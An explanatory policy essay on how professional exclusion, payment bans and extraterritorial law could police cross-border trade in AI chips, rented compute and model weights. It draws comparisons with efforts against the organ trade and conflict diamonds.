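# Policing cross-border trade in AI chips and model weights through professional bodies, payment bans and national laws that apply abroad

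## What is traded, and what enforcement without a central authority means

States ban or license trade in certain goods although no international body can stop the trade itself. Human organs are one example, and advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) became another in October 2022, when the United States restricted their export to China. No world inspectorate exists for AI chips or the AI models that run on them, so governments that want to control either have to rely on existing instruments. Three matter most, and opponents of the organ trade use all of them. A professional or industry body can shut offenders out of its trade (professional exclusion). A government can forbid payment for the good, or forbid banks and insurers to handle the deal (payment prohibition). A state can also apply its own law to conduct in other countries (extraterritorial law).

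How far any of them works depends heavily on the good, and AI crosses borders in more than one form.

### Chips, hosted access and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They get it by buying specialised chips or renting time on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a system that could halt large training runs, measures compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

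A purchased chip is shipped from manufacturer to server maker to data-centre operator. The buyer gets a machine that runs for years, can be used for any purpose and can be resold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for thinking that chips can be controlled. Training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and regulators can count arithmetic operations. Data, algorithms and trained models lack this combination. But a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. This method also cannot detect servers stored in a warehouse, because they draw no power.

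When a customer rents chips instead of buying them, the chips stay in the data centre. The customer sends programs and data over a network and keeps the results, which may include a newly trained model. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became a separate trade in the mid-2020s. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers.

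Hosted access is narrower than renting chips. The customer sends requests to a model and receives answers, while the provider keeps the model's weights on its own servers and can close the account at any time. The customer keeps the answers, which a developer can use to train another model (a practice known as distillation), but cannot run the original model without the provider. When export lawyers write about "remote access", they mostly mean renting chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses the phrase for computing power in another company's data center, typically rented capacity.

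Weights are the file of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model with modest supporting software and enough compute. Developers of closed weights keep the file on servers they own or contract for, while developers of open weights publish it for anyone to download. The file can be uploaded, carried on a drive, or stolen. The recipient then has the model indefinitely and can alter it or pass it on, but the original holder still has it too, unlike someone who hands over a kidney or a chip. The only thing the recipient may still lack is hardware to run the model, so controls on chips also limit, to some degree, what people can do with weights.

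### Export, re-export, in-country transfer and deemed export

The legal terms that matter most for these goods come from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines four events that can each require a licence. The examples below are invented.

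| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | A Californian firm ships AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia |
| Re-export | Sending an item that is subject to the regulations from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer sells the servers on to a firm in Vietnam |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within the same foreign country | The servers stay in Malaysia, but a neighbouring company takes them over |
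| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A foreign doctoral student in Nevada reads controlled chip-design documents |

Re-export and in-country transfer are offences only because BIS applies its rules to items of US origin wherever they are. Transit does not count as a separate step, so if the Californian firm sends servers to Vietnam by way of Singapore, the shipment legally counts as an export to Vietnam.

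Unlike other exports, a deemed export involves nothing leaving the country. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that these exports are controlled because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The definition covers "technology" and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Model weights don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A January 2025 rule gave the weights of advanced models their own control number, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed it in November 2026.

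For files in general, the law depends more on who can read them than on where they are. A company that sends unclassified software abroad under end-to-end encryption that meets the official standards has not exported it, unless it deliberately stores the software in a country on BIS's list D:5, which includes China. Anyone who hands over the decryption key knowing that this will release the software needs the same permission as for the software itself. Published information and software generally fall outside the regulations, which is important for open weights.

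This vocabulary fitted services badly. For years BIS advised that a firm renting out computing capacity was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", and so exported nothing. The rule of November 2026 instead regulates large-scale rental through the hardware. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts supplying enough of their capacity to companies based in China. BIS counts that change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved or changed owner.

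### Who detects, who identifies, who makes it costly

Enforcing any of these rules requires noticing a breach, working out who is responsible and making that person worse off. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead distinguish between setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They also count measures that block a breach in advance as enforcement, as when an employer withholds income tax before paying wages. The same applies here, since a supplier who refuses a suspicious order makes the buyer worse off before any harm occurs.

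Both Ansari and Al Ramiah and colleagues use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, as their model of a central authority. A state under IAEA safeguards declares its material and sites. Inspectors then measure stocks, seal containers and compare what they find with the declaration, so one body with a right of entry does most of the detecting. Identifying the offender is usually easy because each state answers for the material it has declared. The agency's board reports non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, and the Council or individual states may then impose sanctions. Inspection is therefore much more centralised than punishment, even in this standard example of a central regime.

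*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats centralisation as a matter of degree and finds drawbacks in both centralised and fragmented governance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A powerful central body also faces a trade-off over membership, because strict duties deter states from joining and loose ones achieve little. Fragmented regimes, however, can work against each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The paper compares arrangements among international organisations, whereas the design discussed here is more dispersed because it leaves much of the work to private parties and to single states acting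 alone.

Under a dispersed design, a customs officer, a bank's compliance desk or a cloud operator's billing department may notice a breach, and a supplier who knows the customer or a prosecutor with a subpoena may identify who committed it. The offender may be fined, lose a licence, be expelled from a professional society, or find that nobody will sell to them any more. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how American regulators require firms to write contracts that reserve a right to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those found in violation. He considers this a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that it could create a large area of unaccountable authority if they design it badly. When the state punishes firms for failing to carry out such checks, the arrangement is enforced self-regulation. The November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau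 of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), takes this form. It requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them.

The obvious weakness of enforcement without a central authority is coordination between enforcers. A party that sees a breach may have no power to punish it, no duty to report it, and perhaps no idea whom to tell.

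### The three instruments and their near relations

Professional exclusion resembles a voluntary code of conduct and often starts as one, but it takes something away from members who break the rules, such as membership, the right to publish or train, supplies or customers. A practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether the last person who broke the rule lost any of these. The strength of exclusion also depends on what membership is worth, and a surgeon's licence is worth far more than a company's signature on an industry pledge.

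A payment ban makes it illegal to buy a good at any price, whereas a tax raises the price but lets anyone willing to pay it buy lawfully. A ban can also bind people who never handle the good, such as the bank that transfers the money or the insurer that covers the shipment. It does not apply to goods transferred without payment.

Extraterritorial law and treaties both apply across borders, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and they enforce it with their own police and courts. An extraterritorial law is one state's decision about people elsewhere, whose own government may object or have contrary rules. Under BIS's regulations, complying with either US or foreign law does not excuse a breach of the other. A state cannot normally send its police abroad, so to enforce such a law it needs leverage over something the foreign party wants. For example, under the November 2026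 rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, and foreign firms involved may be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

In practice the instruments overlap. A ban on dollar payments is extraterritorial when it binds a bank in Dubai, and a treaty can require its members to punish their own citizens for what they do abroad.

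### When a gatekeeper can enforce a rule

All three instruments rely on gatekeepers, private parties who can block a trade by refusing to cooperate. The theory comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it, but could disrupt it by withholding their help. He was thinking of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

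*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeping. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Private incentives to act as gatekeepers must be missing or too weak. The gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent customers when a supplier becomes suspicious of everybody.

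Huang, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, restates Kraakman's condition about incentives as a requirement that gatekeepers already have an incentive to act. In Kraakman's own wording, as Zittrain quotes it, weak private incentives are the reason for the law to step in. The two versions can be reconciled, because a gatekeeper with some motive of its own is easier to supervise but needs a legal duty only if that motive is too weak to make it act.

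*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) objects that penalising gatekeepers makes sense only if it adds deterrence more cheaply than penalising the wrongdoers and their firms directly, which is very hard to show. The objection has less force across borders, where wrongdoers are often beyond the reach of any court willing to try them. But it still applies to the costs, because checking every buyer burdens many honest ones.

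Kraakman wrote about liability in general. Adapted to a cross-border trade, his conditions come down to four questions about any party that might serve as gatekeeper:

1. Is the gatekeeper indispensable to the trade?
2. Can it see the breach?
3. Does it lose by refusing?
4. Can the trade go round it?

A kind of help is indispensable if a task can't be done without it, as a transplant can't be done without a surgeon. People can still get round a rule that binds particular helpers if others outside the rule will provide the same help, or if a new technique makes that help unnecessary. Zittrain's example is file-sharing. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but according to Zittrain the judgment had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newest networks often had no central service left to shut down.

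Customers who cannot buy AI chips depend on cloud operators that rent them out, but customers who already have chips do not need these operators. Operators can see a lot about how their chips are used. Ansari notes that the records they already keep include hardware type, chip-hours, network layout and power draw, and reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. However, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and knowing that a job is AI training does not reveal who is behind the customer.

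An operator that refuses a customer loses rent, so its willingness to refuse depends on what it would lose by accepting. On WilmerHale's reading of the 2026 rule, if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter selling it chips knows of a violation. This puts the operator's own chip supply at risk and so adds pressure to refuse. The weakest point is that customers can get around a refusal. As Ansari notes, a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several providers or jurisdictions. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share workloads "as a unified whole", but a customer who rents from unconnected operators, each of which sees only its own part, may stay below the threshold at every one of them.

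## The trade in human organs, where all three instruments are used

In most countries, more patients need transplants than there are donated organs, and some can afford to buy an organ instead of waiting. Most sellers are poor. Kidneys are the most commonly sold organ because a healthy person can live with one. *Transplant tourism among kidney transplant patients in Eastern Nigeria* lists four routes, following the researcher Yosuke Shimazono. The patient may travel to the donor's country for the transplant, or the donor may travel to the patient's. The two may also travel together from one country to a hospital in another, or travel from different countries to a hospital in a third.

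All four routes end in an operating theatre. A laboratory must first check that donor and patient are compatible. Surgeons, supported by a full hospital team, then remove the organ and implant it quickly, because organs do not survive long outside the body. For as long as the organ works, the patient takes drugs that stop the immune system from attacking it, which a doctor has to prescribe and keep adjusting. Someone who buys a kidney abroad therefore comes home with a fresh scar and a need for prescriptions, and a kidney specialist (a nephrologist) will soon know about the transplant.

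Surgeons are about as indispensable as gatekeepers can be, but they do less well on the other three questions. A surgeon may not realize an organ was bought if the seller poses as the patient's cousin. Surgeons also lose a fee when they refuse to operate, and a patient they turn away can try a country with laxer rules.

### How nearly every country came to ban organ sales

The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968, which first regulated organ donation in the United States, did not mention trade. *Ending the organ trade* recounts how H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia physician who had lost his registration, later founded the International Kidney Exchange to buy kidneys from living people. Existing law could not stop him, so Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act in 1984, which effectively banned the trade.

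The World Health Organization (WHO) also opposed organ sales. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, began work in 1987 on principles that called on all countries to ban the sales, and endorsed them in 1991. Newspaper advertisements for kidneys and the case of Turkish farmers who sold theirs in London helped shape the debate. The assembly unanimously endorsed an updated version of the principles in 2010. According to *The Global Role of Kidney Transplantation*, almost every country with a transplant programme, and some without one, has made it illegal to buy or sell organs.

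These bans allow some payments to donors because they usually distinguish compensation from financial gain. The Council of Europe's convention on organ trafficking (2015), for example, does not count lost earnings or justifiable expenses as financial gain. A state can therefore cover a donor's travel costs and lost wages without creating a market.

For a long time, national bans on organ sales did not cover citizens who bought a kidney abroad. In 2004 the World Health Assembly urged states to protect vulnerable groups from "transplant tourism", but, as *Cross-Border Quest* points out, its resolution did not prohibit patients from buying organs in other countries.

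### The Declaration of Istanbul and its rules for the profession

Doctors tried to close this gap themselves. The Transplantation Society, an international body of transplant professionals, and the International Society of Nephrology held a summit in Istanbul from 30 April to 2 May 2008. The participants issued *The declaration of Istanbul on organ trafficking and transplant tourism* (2008), which *Cross-Border Quest* describes as the first document by transplant professionals to define and condemn transplant tourism.

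The Declaration condemns only some travel for transplants. *Should Physicians Be Permitted to Refuse Follow-Up Care to Patients* quotes its definition of transplant tourism, which covers travel that involves trafficking or commerce in organs, and travel where the organs, staff and hospitals devoted to foreigners undermine a country's ability to treat its own population. A hospital can therefore breach the Declaration even if nobody has sold an organ. The 2018 revision defines organ trafficking as removing organs without valid consent or for financial gain, handling or transplanting such organs, bribing health workers or officials, recruiting donors or recipients for profit, or attempting any of these. The professional standard now covers much the same conduct as the crimes in the Council of Europe's convention.

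The Declaration is not law. *Doctor can I buy a new kidney?* notes that a professional code can become as important as a law where no law exists, as the Nuremberg Code did in Europe, but that the Declaration has not done so. Any force it has comes from professional bodies that are willing to withhold something.

Professional bodies can withhold membership, among other things. *Epistemic Communities, Human Rights, and the Global Diffusion of Legislation* quotes an earlier guideline of The Transplantation Society, under which no surgeon or team may take part in buying or selling organs, directly or indirectly. Violation "may be cause for expulsion", so the society decides whether to expel a member. The threat of expulsion does not reach surgeons who never joined.

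The Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group, which doctors set up to promote and uphold the Declaration, has more detailed rules for conferences. Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group's *Resources* sets them out for organisations that have endorsed the Declaration:

- Authors who submit an abstract attest that their work followed the Declaration's principles and that no organs or tissues came from executed prisoners.
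- Reviewers look closely at submissions from countries that the WHO has designated as trafficking "hotspots".
- Reviewers tag an abstract that raises concern, and the organisers put questions to the authors. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or never comes, they reject the abstract.
- Organisers do not invite speakers known to have taken part in prohibited practices, unless the speaker gives credible assurance of having stopped or has come to debate the Declaration itself.

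The group says it wants to avoid giving academic prestige to people whose practices undermine the Declaration. Being denied that prestige matters to an ambitious surgeon at a university hospital, but probably not to one who runs a private clinic for foreign patients and doesn't want to publish. The checks also rely on attestation, because reviewers see an abstract and not the hospital's records. The exception for people who have stopped is sensible because it gives offenders a reason to change.

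### Executed prisoners in China, and how journals applied the rule

China has been the hardest test of professional exclusion. For years its national policy allowed hospitals to transplant organs from executed prisoners, a practice the Declaration rejects. In January 2012 Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced that the Journal of Clinical Investigation would no longer consider papers on human organ transplantation without evidence that the donor had consented freely. Other journals have similar policies.

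Rogers, Robertson and colleagues examined how journals had applied such standards in *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (BMJ Open, 2019). They searched three databases for English-language papers from January 2000 to April 2017 on recipients of hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China, and found 445, covering 85,477 transplants.

| What the papers reported | Number of papers |
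|---|---|
| Did not say whether organs came from executed prisoners | 412 (92.5%) |
| Did not say that organ donors had consented | 439 (99%) |
| Reported approval by a research ethics committee | 324 (73%) |

Only six papers said that the donors had consented, so at least 318 reported an ethics committee's approval without saying so. Only 33 said whether the organs came from prisoners. Of the papers that denied using prisoners' organs, 19 are hard to believe because they covered 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

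The review is good evidence that editors and peer reviewers seldom asked whether organs came from prisoners. But a missing statement does not prove that a particular organ did. The search also starts eight years before the Declaration, so some of the papers predate the rules that journals adopted under it.

Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract the papers pending investigation, but did not follow up with the journals. Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025) counted 44 retractions by October 2025, about a tenth of the papers. At least 17 others still carried only an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of doubts, which journals had attached in 2019 or 2020. Retractions picked up in 2025, and Rogers thinks the reason may be emails from Simone Francis, a volunteer with the International Coalition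 to End Transplant Abuse in China. Francis wrote to each of the 173 journals in late 2024 and 2025, and some never replied. The publisher Elsevier traced eight retractions in one of its journals to the coalition's first contact with that journal in August 2023. It said that each journal's editor-in-chief decides independently whether to retract.

Two notices about the same hospital in Guangzhou show how slowly information passes between enforcers. *Retraction* (2019), a notice in PLOS ONE about a liver study, reports that the study's authors admitted that most organs transplanted at the First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University between 2004 and 2008 had come from executed prisoners. Transplant International had published a paper on emergency liver transplants performed there between 2006 and 2010. *Retraction* (2026) records that the journal withdrew this paper only in July 2026,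 after someone alerted it to the Rogers review. By then the admission had been public for seven years, and the paper's authors had benefited from the publication for more than a decade. No one had the job of checking other journals for papers from the same hospital.

The wider campaign may have done more than the publication record suggests. According to *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026), an official committee announced on 3 December 2014 that hospitals would stop using prisoners' organs from 1 January 2015 and rely on voluntary donation. *Doctor can I buy a new kidney?* gives the Declaration some credit for forcing governments, including China's, to take a position. But nobody outside China has fully verified the change. A commentary on the BMJ's website criticises The Transplantation Society for endorsing China's denials after reviewing a handful of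 hospitals on visits organised by China. It also says China has not agreed to repeated requests for inspection from the UN Committee Against Torture and others. The society's leaders had argued in 2016 that engagement would help reform. They had a point, because a profession that excludes everyone loses contact with reformers, but visits arranged by the host are a poor way to inspect hospitals.

### Israel stops paying for illegal transplants abroad

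Before 2008, Israel was an extreme case of the border gap. Its health funds, which provide basic medical insurance, reimbursed patients for organs bought abroad, and the authorities tolerated this because organs were scarce at home. Human Trafficking Search's *Israel became hub in international organ trade over past decade* quotes a critic, Yisraeli, who said that banning purchases at home while funding them abroad sent a "dual and highly problematic message". He also complained that the funds were careless about where the organs came from.

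Israel's Organ Transplant Law of March 2008 forbids anyone to receive anything in return for an organ, whether from their own body or someone else's. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* explains that a transplant abroad must comply with both the host country's law and Israeli law, and that insurers may reimburse only transplants that do. The rule is a payment ban that depends on conduct in another country. Patients challenged it in court, and *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* reports that a judge dismissed a suit against the Phoenix Insurance Company, which had refused to cover a transplant in Kosovo.

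The number of Israelis who had kidney transplants abroad then fell steeply. *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased and living donor kidney* reports a median of 143 a year in 2006–2008 and fewer than 45 a year in 2009–2011, with annual counts of 155 in 2006 and 35 in 2011. The magazine Tablet reports that the 2013 figure was a quarter of the earlier peak and that most of the remaining cases were lawful, because many countries offer some organs to foreign candidates. These counts are probably fairly complete, since almost every returning patient needs aftercare in Israel.

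How much of the fall came from the insurance rule is harder to say, because other things changed in the same years:

- The state began to reimburse living donors for their expenses. *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* credits this with part of the fall in transplant tourism and reports that living donation doubled over about eight years.
- A new allocation system gave priority to patients who were themselves registered as donors, and 2013 was its first full year.
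- A programme of kidney exchange started in 2011, The Forward's *Israel Sees Spike in Organ Donation* reports. A relative who is not a match for one patient gives to another, and the first patient receives a kidney through the same network.
- A faith-based organisation, the subject of *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation*, began arranging donations from living people.
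- Other countries closed their doors. In the Philippines the number of foreigners receiving kidneys fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011.

The Forward describes 2010 as a particularly poor year for transplants inside Israel. The large rise, to 384 operations, came only in 2011, after transplants abroad had already dropped. More donation at home therefore cannot explain the first fall, and the end of insurance funding and the closing of foreign programmes are likelier causes. The growth in living donation probably does more to explain why the number of transplants abroad stayed low. Nobody can separate the effects cleanly, because Israel introduced most of these measures as one package.

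The insurance rule was easier to enforce than a criminal ban on patients, because there are few health funds, they keep records, and a patient who wants reimbursement has to tell them where the operation took place. But patients who can pay the whole bill themselves can ignore the rule. According to the China Organ Harvest Research Center, the American Public Health Association urged governments in 2020 to adopt a similar rule, forbidding insurers to reimburse transplants from illegal or unidentified sources.

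### Prosecuting people for what they do abroad

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened its Convention against Trafficking in Human Organs for signature in March 2015. Existing treaties dealt with people whom traffickers had coerced or deceived, but did not adequately cover donors who had agreed to the removal (Council of Europe, 2015). Parties to the convention must therefore make it a crime to remove an organ without the donor's consent, or for financial gain even if the donor agreed. They must also punish those who knowingly implant such organs, transport them, recruit donors or patients for profit, or bribe health workers.

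The convention focuses on the people who make the trade possible. A state must make surgeons liable, but it may choose whether to prosecute sellers and patients. Some governments said during the negotiations that they would never prosecute a donor. Penalties must include imprisonment, and states must also make it possible either to close the establishments used or to ban offenders from the relevant professional activity. A court can impose such a ban even on a surgeon who doesn't belong to a professional society.

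Article 10 requires each party to be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory and offences its nationals or habitual residents commit anywhere in the world. The drafters considered nationality particularly important because some states where trafficking takes place lack the will, resources or laws to pursue it. For the same reason, a prosecution for conduct abroad must not depend on a complaint from the victim or a report from the state where the crime happened.

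But the convention lets each state opt out of these parts, and several have. *Council of Europe Convention against Trafficking in Human Organs*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists their reservations. France will prosecute its nationals for offences abroad only if the act is also a crime in the other country, and only after a complaint from the victim or an official report from that country's authorities. If a French surgeon operates on paid donors in a country that tolerates the trade, the donors are unlikely to complain because they have taken money, and the government is unlikely to report the surgeon. France has in effect restored the obstacle that the drafters tried to remove. Spain and Slovenia will not apply the rule on residents. The United Kingdom, which has signed but not ratified, reserved the right not to apply the rules on nationals or residents.

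The treaty also has few parties. Azerbaijan's ratification in May 2026 brought the number to 16, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Costa Rica is the only party outside Europe. Italy, Poland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom signed the treaty the day it opened for signature in 2015 but had still not ratified it by July 2026. China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not signed.

Some countries have passed their own laws, as Israel did with its funding rule. Canada has given its courts jurisdiction over trafficking in persons abroad, including trafficking for organ removal. A law against trafficking in persons may not cover cases where the seller consented and was paid. Such cases led the Council of Europe to write a separate treaty.

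Nobody appears to publish a count of prosecutions under these extraterritorial clauses, so there is no way to tell whether they deter anyone. Two known cases did not require a state to apply its law abroad, because they arose in the country where the operation took place or was planned. In one, which the lawyer Jean Allain analysed in 2011, a South African hospital admitted guilt. In the other, which the Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group lists, Spanish police arrested five people after a wealthy Lebanese man offered up to €40,000 for part of a liver.

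### Why doctors won the bans but not full enforcement

Israel and Pakistan were both major participants in the organ trade, Israel mainly through its buyers and Pakistan through its sellers and clinics, and they banned it at roughly the same time. *The politics of combating the organ trade* (Efrat 2013) attributes both bans to campaigning by local physicians, media coverage of the abuses, and support from the international medical community.

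The companion study by Efrat (2013), *Combating the kidney commerce*, treats organ trafficking as a "most-likely case" for civil society, one where campaigners had unusually good chances. Physicians know the subject, the public tends to trust them, and few people will openly defend buying kidneys from the poor. Campaigners who failed here could hardly expect to succeed against other cross-border crimes. They won laws in Pakistan and Israel, but neither government fully enforced them. Efrat concludes that civil society had a limited but real effect, as Pakistan's part in the trade declined and Israel's declined more.

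Efrat also examines why enforcement differed between Israel and Pakistan. Part of the reason is probably whom each government had to confront. Israel could cut demand by instructing a few health funds, which had no strong reason to resist a rule that saved them money. Pakistan had to act against surgeons, hospitals and brokers who earned their living from foreign patients and could offer officials some of that money. This is an inference from how the two trades worked, but it fits what happened in Pakistan. In 2011, some years after the ban, the transplant surgeon Adib Rizvi was still publicly telling the government to stop the organ trade or quit.

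Some physicians campaigned for the bans, while others carried out the illegal operations. The campaigners could not make the police act against their colleagues.

### Doctors who look away, and the trade that remains

The evidence that professionals look away is much better for journals than for clinics, because papers are public and consultations are private. A doctor in the patient's home country might not ask many questions, because a patient who returns with a bought kidney needs drugs at once and may lose the organ without them. Refusing treatment punishes the patient after the sale and does nothing for the seller. *Should Physicians Be Permitted to Refuse Follow-Up Care to Patients* discusses whether doctors in Japan may refuse such patients. The question is hard because the duty to treat conflicts with the wish to deter. Reporting the case without naming the patient would avoid part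 of this conflict. The doctor is best placed to notice a purchase, and the report would provide information about the clinics and brokers behind it.

Doctors have a better opportunity to intervene before the patient leaves. Transplant candidates need a medical assessment and records, and a nephrologist who hears that a patient plans to buy a kidney can explain the risks and offer alternatives. The Custodian Group publishes a brochure for such patients in 18 languages. But patients are harder to persuade when they otherwise face years of dialysis.

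The trade continues. *The Global Role of Kidney Transplantation*, written around 2012, names China and Pakistan among the countries where illegal sales continued despite the bans and describes new entrants drawn by the profits. Enforcement in one place moves business elsewhere. In August 2014, six years after Israel's law, Kevin Sack reported in the New York Times that brokers in Israel were recruiting desperate kidney patients for transplants in Costa Rica. Costa Rica ratified the Council of Europe's convention in 2021.

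Some scholars conclude that the ban is a mistake. Frederike Ambagtsheer and Willem Weimar, writing in the American Journal of Transplantation, used criminology to argue that banning the trade is not effective. Supporters of a regulated market usually argue that patients die waiting, that a ban does not remove their willingness to pay, and that illegal brokers keep most of the money while sellers get poor care and have no legal remedy. If the state were the only buyer, they say, it could set a fair price, screen sellers, guarantee their aftercare and allocate kidneys by medical need instead of wealth.

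Iran is the one country that has tried something close to this. The government and the patient each pay part of the price, and the programme serves only Iranian nationals. Iran claims to meet its own need for kidneys, which no other country does by this method. Opponents dispute this, and one article on the Custodian Group's list calls the empty waiting list a myth. *The Global Role of Kidney Transplantation* also objects that donation after death developed slowly in Iran, which held back transplants of hearts, livers and lungs, and that sellers are poorer than the people who receive their kidneys.

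The paper treats these problems as proof that commerce in organs causes the same harm everywhere, but evidence from one country can't establish that. Donation after death may have grown slowly in Iran for other reasons, and most advocates of a regulated market don't want patients to pay part of the price, as they do in Iran. The objection about inequality is harder to answer, because a payment large enough to change someone's mind will attract mainly people who need money. A market confined to citizens would also have little effect on the cross-border trade, since foreigners could not buy in it and would still look for kidneys elsewhere.

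Israel responded to the shortage differently. It increased living donation by reimbursing donors for their losses, without paying them for the organ. The line between reimbursement and payment is still disputed. In the United States, the proposed End Kidney Deaths Act would give tax credits to people who donate a kidney to a stranger. A March 2025 article listed by the Custodian Group warns that this could irreversibly harm organ donation.

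## Professional and industry bodies as enforcers

A transplant surgeon depends on other surgeons for training, a licence, a hospital post and a reputation. Colleagues who disapprove of the organ trade can therefore seriously harm the career of a surgeon who takes part in it, and the Declaration of Istanbul relies on this. Trade associations have much less power over their members, which are companies that pay dues for help in doing business. A company that loses its membership can usually go on selling. An association that polices sales also has to act against the income of the members who fund it.

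Nobody needs a licence to design an AI chip, build a server or train a model, so industry bodies in AI are closer to trade associations than to the bodies that regulate doctors. Diamond and synthetic DNA companies have tried to police their own sales for much longer.

### Self-regulation with and without the state behind it

Under pure self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules, checks its own members and decides what to do about offenders. A company that breaks the rules may damage its reputation or lose its membership, but it has broken no law. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an alternative called enforced self-regulation in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Firms write rules that suit their business and do most of the checking, while a public agency approves the rules and can punish firms that break them. The term also covers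 cases where the state writes the rule and leaves only the checking to firms, as with the chip rule of November 2026. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if persuasion fails.

The threat of punishment seems to have worked on banks. Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* points out that large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff because they face massive fines for failing to check their customers. TD Bank paid almost $2 billion over weak money-laundering controls. The essay argues that chip companies have put profit first, and that only regulatory threats and bad publicity will change that. The penalty it cites from the chip sector was much smaller, $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design technology. Banks also see their customers' payments, while a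 chip designer may see only the first sale.

### Diamonds and the warranty on every invoice

Rebel groups in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries financed wars by selling rough diamonds. In 2002 governments, campaigners and companies including De Beers created the Kimberley Process to keep these stones off the market. *The Lion that Didn't Roar* (Davidson, 2016) explains that the exporting government certifies each package of rough diamonds as conflict-free, and that delegations of officials, industry representatives and campaigners visit countries to check compliance. The Process can suspend or expel a country for serious breaches. Participants may trade only with one another (Kimberley Process, *About KP*), so a suspended or expelled country loses its lawful customers.

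The Kimberley Process has no judicial or legislative authority. According to the World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process*, the participating states administer and enforce its rules under their own laws.

The certificates cover only rough stones, so the World Diamond Council, which represents large producers, jewellers and exchanges, introduced its System of Warranties in 2003. It requires sellers to warrant in writing on every invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free. The scheme is voluntary and extends to polished stones and jewellery, according to AWDC's *The Kimberley Process*. A buyer given a false warranty presumably has a claim against the seller, but would first have to find out that it was false.

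Davidson cites the Kimberley Process's estimate that conflict diamonds make up less than 1% of the world's rough diamond trade, and the Process now claims that 99.8% of diamonds come from conflict-free sources. These figures deserve some caution, because the Process produces them itself and counts only diamonds that rebel groups have used to finance their activities. Peace in Angola, Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire would also have reduced the number of conflict diamonds, even without certificates. A more certain achievement is that a very secretive trade now publishes statistics.

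The Kimberley Process did not use its sanction of expulsion against Zimbabwe, although police and soldiers controlled the Marange diamond fields with great brutality and civilian casualties ran into the hundreds. In June 2011, its chair endorsed sales of Marange diamonds without the participants' agreement, and campaigners walked out of the meeting in Kinshasa. Part of the dispute was whether these stones counted as conflict diamonds. Davidson also lists Venezuela and Angola as cases of serious non-compliance where the Process seemed unable to act.

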